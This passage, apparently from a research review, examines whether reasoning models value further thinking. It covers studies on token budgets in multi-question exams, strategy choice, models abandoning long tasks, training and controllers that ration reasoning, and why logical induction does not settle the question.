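| Moderate, few points | 1 | 40% | 80% | 0.4 |

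A model that simply wrote more on harder questions would write the most on the very hard one, where it gains the least, while a model that acted as if it valued thinking for its results would write the most on the moderate question worth 10 points. The second model would also write less on that question if its points fell or the price of tokens rose. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the stakes, the price or the expected gain while keeping everything else the same.

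Working longer on harder questions is by itself only weak evidence that a model values further thinking. A calculator doing long division takes more steps when the numbers are longer, but it does not value the extra steps.

A model can also reason for longer when a question is more uncertain, even if the extra reasoning isn't expected to improve its answer. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to rate everyday inferences from 0 to 100, such as whether an accident on the highway made traffic worse than usual. Gemini 3 tended to reason for longer about the inferences on which people disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.50. A follow-up with 30 inferences compared low and high reasoning effort in several models, and the extra effort never produced a statistically significant change in a median rating.

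If thinking for longer leaves the rating unchanged, it has little value, however uncertain the question is. But a median over repeated answers can hide a reduction in random error that would help someone who asks only once. The ratings also have no right answers, so nobody can calculate what the extra thinking was worth.

### Exams with one shared budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models a version of a timed school exam. Each model saw 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions at once, along with the points each was worth, and had a single budget of reasoning tokens for all of them. It could take the questions in any order, skip some and return to others. It then wrote its answers in a separate step that didn't count towards the budget. The models were two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

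The researchers made 50 exams of each length and reused the same questions with different orders and points. To measure effort, they attributed each stretch of reasoning to the question number that the model had mentioned last. They then calculated rank correlations, where +1 would mean that effort always rises with the other quantity and −1 that it always falls. These are the averages over all seven models:

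| Effort compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

Models put less effort into later questions, especially in longer exams. They mostly worked through the questions in the order presented, and the correlation between the two orders was 0.68. Point values were assigned at random from 1 to 15 and had almost no relation to effort. The average correlation was 0.11, though the three Qwen3 models scored between 0.17 and 0.23 on the longest exams, while the DeepSeek-V4 models were near zero.

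Fan and colleagues interpret the weakening link with difficulty as a sign that models react to hard questions instead of planning for them, continuing for as long as they can once they have started. The weakening alone doesn't show this, because a good exam-taker who is short of time would also spend less time on the hard questions. The effect of position is harder to explain as good planning, because the exams put questions in random order.

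The models left many questions untouched in longer exams. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in 5-question exams but only 40% in 20-question exams. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reached only 23% of the questions in the longest exams.

To check whether the models at least chose the right questions, the researchers had each model attempt every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. They divided each question's points by the tokens the model used, counting wrong answers as zero. For example, a 12-point question answered correctly in 2,000 tokens yields 6 points per 1,000 tokens, while a 15-point question answered correctly in 10,000 tokens yields 1.5.

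In 10-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions that models worked on overlapped by 59% with an equally large set of the best-value questions, the same as a random choice would have given. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. On average, 32% of the tokens in this condition went to questions that the same model had failed when given the large budget for that question alone. Some of this waste is unavoidable, because a model can't predict with certainty which questions it will fail. One failed attempt also doesn't prove that the model could never solve the question.

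Another condition made the order misleading by putting the hard questions first, although the easy ones carried the most points. A sensible exam-taker would start near the end. Compared with exams that put the easy questions first, DeepSeek-V4 Flash lost an average of 16 points out of 100 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro lost 19. Both still tended to work through the questions in the order given. The smaller models mostly lost little or nothing.

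Some of the smaller models did respond to the points by changing their order of work. These are the correlations between the order in which Qwen3-32B worked and the order of presentation, with the hardest questions first each time:

| Questions with the most points | Correlation with the order of presentation |
|---|---|
| The hard ones | 0.55 |
| None, all equal | 0.26 |
| The easy ones | −0.25 |

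The questions and their order were the same in all three conditions, so the point values probably caused the difference. Qwen3-32B tended to start at the front when the hard questions were worth more and towards the back when the easy ones were worth more. The larger of the two DeepSeek-R1 versions shifted in the same direction, from 0.82 to 0.34. Point values therefore somewhat influenced the order of work when they followed a clear pattern, but had little influence on effort when they were random.

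### Whether a plan helps

Instructing the smaller models to plan how to allocate their tokens made them spread their effort across more questions. In 20-question exams, the share of questions they worked on substantially rose from 40% to 54%. Telling them that they could skip questions helped less, and suggesting that they recheck answers did not help. But planning did not make them favour questions worth more points. Their average correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro followed the order of the questions even more closely.

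Fan and colleagues also compared the exams with a simple alternative in which a model received each question separately with an equal share of the budget. With 5 questions, the models did slightly better on the shared budget. With 20 questions, all seven models did worse on the shared budget, by an average of 5 points. Part of that loss may come from putting many questions in one prompt, since they can interfere with each other whatever the budget.

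The exam prompt may have encouraged working in order, because it ended by telling the model to think through each question carefully. The model also had no running count of the tokens it had used, so it may have misjudged how many remained while trying to save some for later questions. Such a misjudgment can't explain why it gave so little weight to points, which were printed beside every question. A similar test on predicting the output of short computer programs showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.99 between the order of work and the order of presentation.

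Nazi and Dipta's *TRIAGE* (2026) tests planning separately by evaluating an allocation that the model must commit to before it begins. In the shared-budget exams, a model could score badly either because it planned badly or because it abandoned a good plan when it met a difficult question. Comparing the same models on both kinds of test would help distinguish these failures.

### Adapting to a problem when thinking is free

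Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave models a table of experimental trials in which each of several variables was on or off, and told them the logical rule that produced the outcome. The models had to find which two variables the rule applied to. The number of possible pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

One way to solve the puzzle is to test each pair against all the trials. Another is to go through the trials one at a time and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables, and used elimination more as the number of variables grew. DeepSeek and Qwen models both did this, with or without special training in reasoning.

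The models' use of elimination also depended on the type of rule. If the outcome requires both variables to be on, a single positive trial rules out every variable that was off. If the outcome requires exactly one of the two to be on, a trial rules out fewer pairs. The models used elimination less with this rule, and the Qwen models hardly used it. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models weigh the benefit of a strategy against the resources it uses. They call this emergent resource rationality, meaning good use of limited resources that arises without a reward for saving them.

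However, the experiment did not penalize longer thinking, and a right answer counted the same on every puzzle. The models adapted their methods to the structure of a problem, which is useful but could also come from imitating how people solve such puzzles. A stronger test would make the models use each method on the same puzzles and check whether they normally choose the one that needs less thinking. Hu and colleagues mention that the reasoning could also be longer because the models have trouble keeping track of many possibilities at once.

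The measurement is also somewhat noisy. Another language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 examples. The number of possible pairs and the number of trials together predicted the choice of strategy only loosely.

The opposite pattern appeared in a harder task. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models the rules of an invented formal language and asked whether those rules could generate a given string of symbols. Standard methods take time proportional to the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long needs about eight times the work. A model that kept using a sound method would have to write much more as the strings grew.

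As the strings became longer, the models wrote more at first, but their output peaked at about 10% of the token limit and then fell. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning the researchers could read, switched from applying the rules to guessing from superficial features as their output fell. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also wrote less after a peak, but their reasoning was hidden. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting".

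The models stopped far short of the token limit, even though unused tokens had no value in this test. Giving up can be rational if success is unlikely and thinking uses resources needed elsewhere, but here an ideal reasoner would have had no reason to stop. The models may have learned in training to keep answers short, and so save tokens even when saving them has no benefit. The researchers tested the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so newer models may persist for longer.

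In these tests, models sometimes thought too much and sometimes too little. In the exams, they reasoned at length about questions they could not solve while easier points remained. In *RELIC*, they gave up on questions where more work could have helped and would have carried no penalty.

### Training a model to ration its effort

The value of computation can also be a training target. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to reason only when the expected benefit justifies the computation required. Later methods teach a model to estimate how much computation it will need before it starts reasoning.

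In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on exams of three mathematics problems, which it had to answer in order within a fixed number of tokens. Before each problem, the model either chose to skip it or predicted whether the solution would take under 256 tokens, between 256 and 512, or more than 512. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded an answer only if it was correct and the predicted length range was right.

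The model improved most when the token budget was small and hard problems came first. With 512 tokens, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, scored 0.49. The trained model's length predictions fell in the right range about 90% of the time.

Better rationing accounts for only part of this improvement, because the training also made the model better at solving the problems. With 4,096 tokens, when the budget mattered much less, the trained model still scored 38% on the exams with hard problems first, compared with 21% for the original. Another version, trained only to get answers right and not to predict lengths, scored 0.68 under the tight budget. Practice under a token limit can evidently teach a model to be brief without teaching it to estimate how many tokens a problem will take.

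The experiment also doesn't show whether the model responds to stakes. The researchers calculated scores with 3 points for the hardest problems and 1 for the easiest, but they applied these points after the model had answered, so it couldn't adjust its effort in response.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained another model of the same size to choose between three modes before answering: almost no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning. The reward for a correct answer depended on the mode and the number of tokens. A correct answer in the briefest mode earned 1.25 after 256 tokens and 0.80 after 3,000, while one in the longest mode earned 1.00 at either length. The briefer modes also had strict token limits during training.

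On MATH-500, the average answer shrank from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. The model mostly used the briefest mode for the easiest questions and the longest mode for the hardest. It saved 76% of the tokens on school mathematics problems, but only 12% on AIME problems, where it usually needed to reason at length.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a correct answer to the user and the price of tokens. If a correct answer is worth $1, the lost accuracy costs 1.4 cents per question. The training saves 1,985 tokens per question, so it is worthwhile if tokens cost more than about $7 per million. If a correct answer is worth $10, that threshold rises to about $70 per million. The model chooses a mode without information about either amount, using a trade-off between accuracy and tokens that its designers set during training.

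An earlier version of the method failed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model had two modes and soon used only one. Kassenaar and colleagues found that correct solutions took about 300 tokens and that reasoning for longer did not solve the puzzles the model had failed. Longer thinking was no more valuable on one puzzle than on another, so the model had nothing to learn about when to use it.

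### Leaving the decision to a controller

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have another program decide when it should keep reasoning. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) state the same stopping rule as Russell and Wefald. They trained a small language model to read another model's reasoning as it develops. At the end of a paragraph, this controller can let the reasoning continue or tell the model to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or conclude.

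The training rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus for shorter correct ones. With a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the controller cut output length by 53% and raised average accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. It also worked on models that weren't used in its training, although for a 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy on mathematics and science stayed about the same.

If accuracy rises while the output halves, the original model was using its tokens badly, no matter how we weigh tokens against accuracy. But the controller also changes how the model reasons, so the gain doesn't come only from stopping at a better time. The controller, rather than the reasoning model, also decides when to stop.

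In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built a larger system for long tasks. The system repeatedly reviews what it has learned, proposes next steps, judges which of them is worth the share of the remaining budget it would use, and assigns the chosen work. The same underlying model performs all four stages by following instructions, with no extra training. It judges value by writing an ordinary assessment rather than by calculating with the formula.

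The researchers compared this system with a simpler one that used the same model but chose each action in a single call, based on the full history. On ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents reconstruct computer programs, each system could call the model up to 1,200 times. With GPT-5.5, the four-stage system passed 71.5% of the tests and the simpler one passed 63.7%. The simpler system stopped after using only about 18% of its calls.

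There was no reward for leaving calls unused, so stopping early made sense only if more work would not have helped. The four-stage system scored higher with the same model, so the model could have made further progress with better direction. But the systems also differed in memory and in how they organised their work, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from judging the value of each step.

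Weighing options also uses up calls. With Claude Opus 4.8 and a limit of 400 calls, the four-stage system scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for the simpler one. With 1,200 calls, the four-stage system led by 67.2% to 65.3%. At the lower limit, the calls it used to decide what to do next would have been more useful for the task itself.

### Preference, habit or someone else's choice

A model sometimes appears to value further thinking, and this has three possible explanations. The model may have something like a preference, in the limited sense that it weighs the expected benefits of more thinking against the drawbacks and acts on the result. It may have acquired a habit of writing more on certain kinds of question because training rewarded this. Or developers and users may have decided how long it thinks.

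If models had a general preference of this kind, they should respond to new stakes and new penalties for thinking longer without special training. The shared-budget exams provide little evidence that they do. The change in Qwen3-32B's order of work is the best evidence for such a preference, but points had only a slight effect on how the same model allocated its tokens. The exams also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

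A habit from training explains more of the results. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model works on one problem at a time and earns a reward for a correct answer. Every problem is worth the same, and the model has no other problems to save tokens for. A model trained this way would learn to keep working on the current problem, as most models did in the exams. The experiments with added training support this explanation, since changing the reward changed how the models used their tokens. But they don't prove that existing models learned their usual behaviour this way, because nobody has trained otherwise identical models with and without competing questions and then given them the exams.

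A habit and a preference can coexist. Training might produce a model that estimates the benefits and drawbacks of further thinking in new situations. One could test this by keeping the question the same, stating a new token penalty and a new reward in the prompt, and measuring whether the amount of thinking changes in the right direction. The model that learned to choose between three modes hasn't passed such a test, because its token penalty was fixed during training.

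People's choices explain much of the variation in how long models think in everyday use. A user who selects maximum effort has already decided that the answer is worth the money. When a program adds "Wait" to make a model continue, the programmer has made that decision. The designers of the four-stage system wrote the instruction to compare each option with the remaining budget. In these cases, the people and software together may use computation sensibly even if the model has no preference about how long it thinks.

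A combination of trained habits and human choices fits the evidence best. It explains most of why reasoning models seem to value further thinking, and it is simpler than assuming that they prefer to think more. The evidence doesn't rule out a weak preference in some models.

### Why logical induction does not settle the matter

A logical inductor has no preference for further thinking either. It comes to expect that its later beliefs will be more accurate, but the algorithm LIA moves from one day to the next on a fixed schedule, regardless of the potential reward or the computation required.

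Rationing its effort badly therefore doesn't make a model less like a logical inductor. If anything, a model that takes exam questions in the order given is closer to LIA than one that looks for the most valuable question first. The resemblance is shallow, though, because LIA has infinitely many days and eventually reaches everything, while a model with 20 questions and a fixed budget loses points for every question it fails to reach. The relevant standard for how a model rations its effort is Russell and Wefald's theory, not logical induction.

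The two theories could still work together. Another program could use a logical inductor's expectations about its own later beliefs to estimate the gain from waiting, then decide whether that gain justifies another day of computation. But those expectations become reliable only over time, so the estimate could be badly wrong on any particular day.

A language model would need similarly good forecasts of what its own thinking will achieve. Suppose each solution to the 100 open conjectures was worth $100 and each attempt cost $30. A controller that trusted the model's average forecast of about a 62% chance of success would have expected a profit of about $32 per attempt. At the actual success rate of about 10%, it would have lost about $20 per attempt.
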